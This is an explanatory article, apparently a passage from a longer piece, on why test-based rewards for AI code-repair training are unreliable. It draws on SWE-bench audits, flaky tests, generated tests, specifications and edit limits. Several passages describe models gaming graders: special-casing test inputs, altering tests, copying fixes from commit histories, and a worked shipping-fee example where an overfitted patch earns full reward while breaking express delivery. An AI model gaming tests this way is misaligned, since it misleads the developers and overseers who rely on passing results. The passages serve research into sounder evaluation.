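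Human reviewers are stricter still. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the repositories reviewed patches by people and by models released up to late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the developers' own merged fixes, and even after adjustment for this, they would have rejected about half of the models' passing patches. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, but others were only badly written, so a maintainer's rejection does not necessarily mean that a patch overfits to the tests.

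### SWE-bench's standing in late 2026

OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, it described an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions. For example, the tests for one pylint issue import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory.

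OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Most of the faults cause fixes to fail unfairly, but human reviewers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. An automated review put that figure at 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

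Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified to study repair, as in the *SWE-Proof* experiments of September 2026. But a high score no longer shows that a model's patches are correct, and a failed test does not always mean that a patch is wrong. A reward computed from tests of this kind has both problems.

### Three failures of a regression gate

A small function shows how a gate can go wrong. It should charge 5 for delivery, nothing on orders of 50 or more, and an extra 10 for express delivery:

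```python
def shipping(total, express=False):
    fee = 0 if total > 50 else 5
    if express:
        fee += 10
    return fee
```

The function wrongly charges 5 on an order of exactly 50. The correct fix replaces `>` with `>=`. The target test requires a charge of 0 on an order of 50. Two previously passing tests require a charge of 5 on an order of 20 and a charge of 0 on an order of 80.

None of these tests uses express delivery. A model could replace the whole body with `return 0 if total >= 50 else 5`, which passes all three tests and earns full reward, although express delivery is now free. The model loses no reward for breaking untested code. A gate can also omit tests it should include. SWE-bench reads results from a text log, and *UTBoost* found that its parser misread names that ran over two lines, recording one Django test as "Regression for #9362". Correcting such errors changed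 the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and exposed 79 patches that should not have passed.

A test can also require the buggy behaviour. Suppose a tool ran the faulty function and saved its answers as tests, including one that expects 15 for an express order of 50. The correct fix returns 10, so it fails this test and gets zero reward. A patch that waives the fee at 50 for standard delivery only would pass every test, so the gate would reward a patch that keeps half of the bug. SWE-bench removes tests that the developers' fix fails, but an unresolved issue has no such fix.

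The third problem is a flaky test, one that passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. Suppose another test fetches the delivery fee from a web service that times out once in 20 runs. If a model writes eight correct repairs, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them fails this test. When exactly one fails, GRPO strongly discourages that repair. Without the timeout, the group would have had no effect on the model. Because the timeouts don't depend on the patch, the penalty favours no kind of repair in the long run, but it makes training noisier.

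Large test suites make false failures more likely. If each of 51 protected tests fails falsely once in 1,000 runs, about 5% of correct repairs would lose their reward. Extending the gate to every test in the repository protects more behaviour but also increases this risk.

Repeated runs help identify the flakiest tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran the tests in question 20 times to filter out flaky ones. A test that fails in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of passing all 20, and one that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 98% chance.

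### Hidden tests

The simplest defence against overfitting is to hide tests from the model, as FixAudit does with its regression set. Models sometimes special-case a test's inputs or alter the test itself, and both are harder when the test is hidden.

Hidden tests can still miss errors. The agents in the SWE-bench studies could not see the tests that graded them, yet many of their accepted patches were wrong on inputs that no test covered. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, add that a hidden test is no longer independent evidence once its results help to choose the patch. A reward uses those results throughout training, so a researcher needs further tests that played no part in the reward to find out whether a gate protects behaviour in general.

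### Generated tests

More tests can cover more behaviour, but each one needs a correct expected result. Although the *SWE-ABS* researchers had the developers' fixes to work from, the tests they added for 53 of the 500 tasks required some peculiarity of the developers' version, and they had to correct these tests by hand. About a quarter of the tests written by FixAudit's Auditor had the wrong expected output.

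Wu and colleagues evaluated generated tests more strictly on SWEPatchTest, a benchmark with 82,579 candidate patches. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled incorrect in only 9% of tasks. The second standard gets harder to meet as more patches are added, and the labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, which may be wrong. Even so, a test that distinguishes the faulty program from one known fix can be unreliable on other repairs, and training produces many of them.

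Some checks need no expected output. Opad, for example, checks C programs only for crashes and memory errors. According to Wu and colleagues, it rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, but adding it to the repair tool SPR led to only one more correctly repaired bug. Qi and colleagues had also found with GenProg that rejecting bad patches does not produce good ones. In training, requiring patches to pass more tests before they earn a reward could likewise leave more groups with no reward at all.

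### Comparison with a reference program

A reference program provides the expected output for any input, so a gate could compare the patched program's output with the reference's and give zero for any difference. Such a gate could also penalise correct patches. Of the 77 differing patches inspected for PatchDiff, 22 were wrong, four were correct, and the other 51 could not be judged from the issue. The gate would have given all 77 zero. In one of the uncertain cases, the reported bug was only that saving a matplotlib figure crashed. With the patch, a saved and reloaded figure had no drawing canvas, whereas the developers' version kept the canvas available.

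A formal specification defines which results are allowed, so it avoids copying accidental details of the reference. *SWE-Proof* gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification and tools for proving that code meets it. The share of issues resolved rose from 85.0% to about 95%, and almost all of those solutions also passed the proof check. A structured specification in ordinary English led to even more patches that passed the tests (97.8%), but only 80.0% of the tasks had a patch that survived the search for differences.

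The specification is hard to obtain. Ma, Mikek and colleagues built theirs with access to the developers' fix. When the model had to write its own, it resolved no more issues than before. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of the faulty ones covered only part of the behaviour the issue required. A new bug normally has neither a reference program nor a correct specification, although both could be used in training on bugs that developers have already fixed.

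### Edit limits and untested behaviour

An edit limit needs no expected outputs, and it covers code that no test reaches. If a model leaves the express-delivery lines alone, it cannot break them. Some evidence supports limiting edits. In PatchDiff's sample of 77, the difference came from extra changes in the agent's patch in 21 cases and from a missing change in only four. Of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong, eight were wrong because of faulty extra changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to what a function returns were much more common in large repairs than in small ones.

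The other 14 wrong patches had different causes, so removing extra changes would not have been enough. The SymPy regression came from a single condition added around an existing check. Smith and colleagues also found that shrinking GenProg's patches did not help them pass more held-out tests.

A designer could penalise only the changed lines that no test runs. Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of each patch's changed code the visible test ran. The median was 100% for patches that also passed the hidden tests and less than 80% for overfitted ones. The averages were closer, at 95% and 90%, so a penalty based on coverage alone would miss many overfitted patches. A test can also run a line without checking its result.

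An edit limit can encourage incomplete fixes when a bug occurs in several places. One scikit-learn function crashed when a user gave a setting as a fraction. An agent corrected only some of the code that handled the setting, so certain fractions still caused an error, and a complete repair needed more changes.
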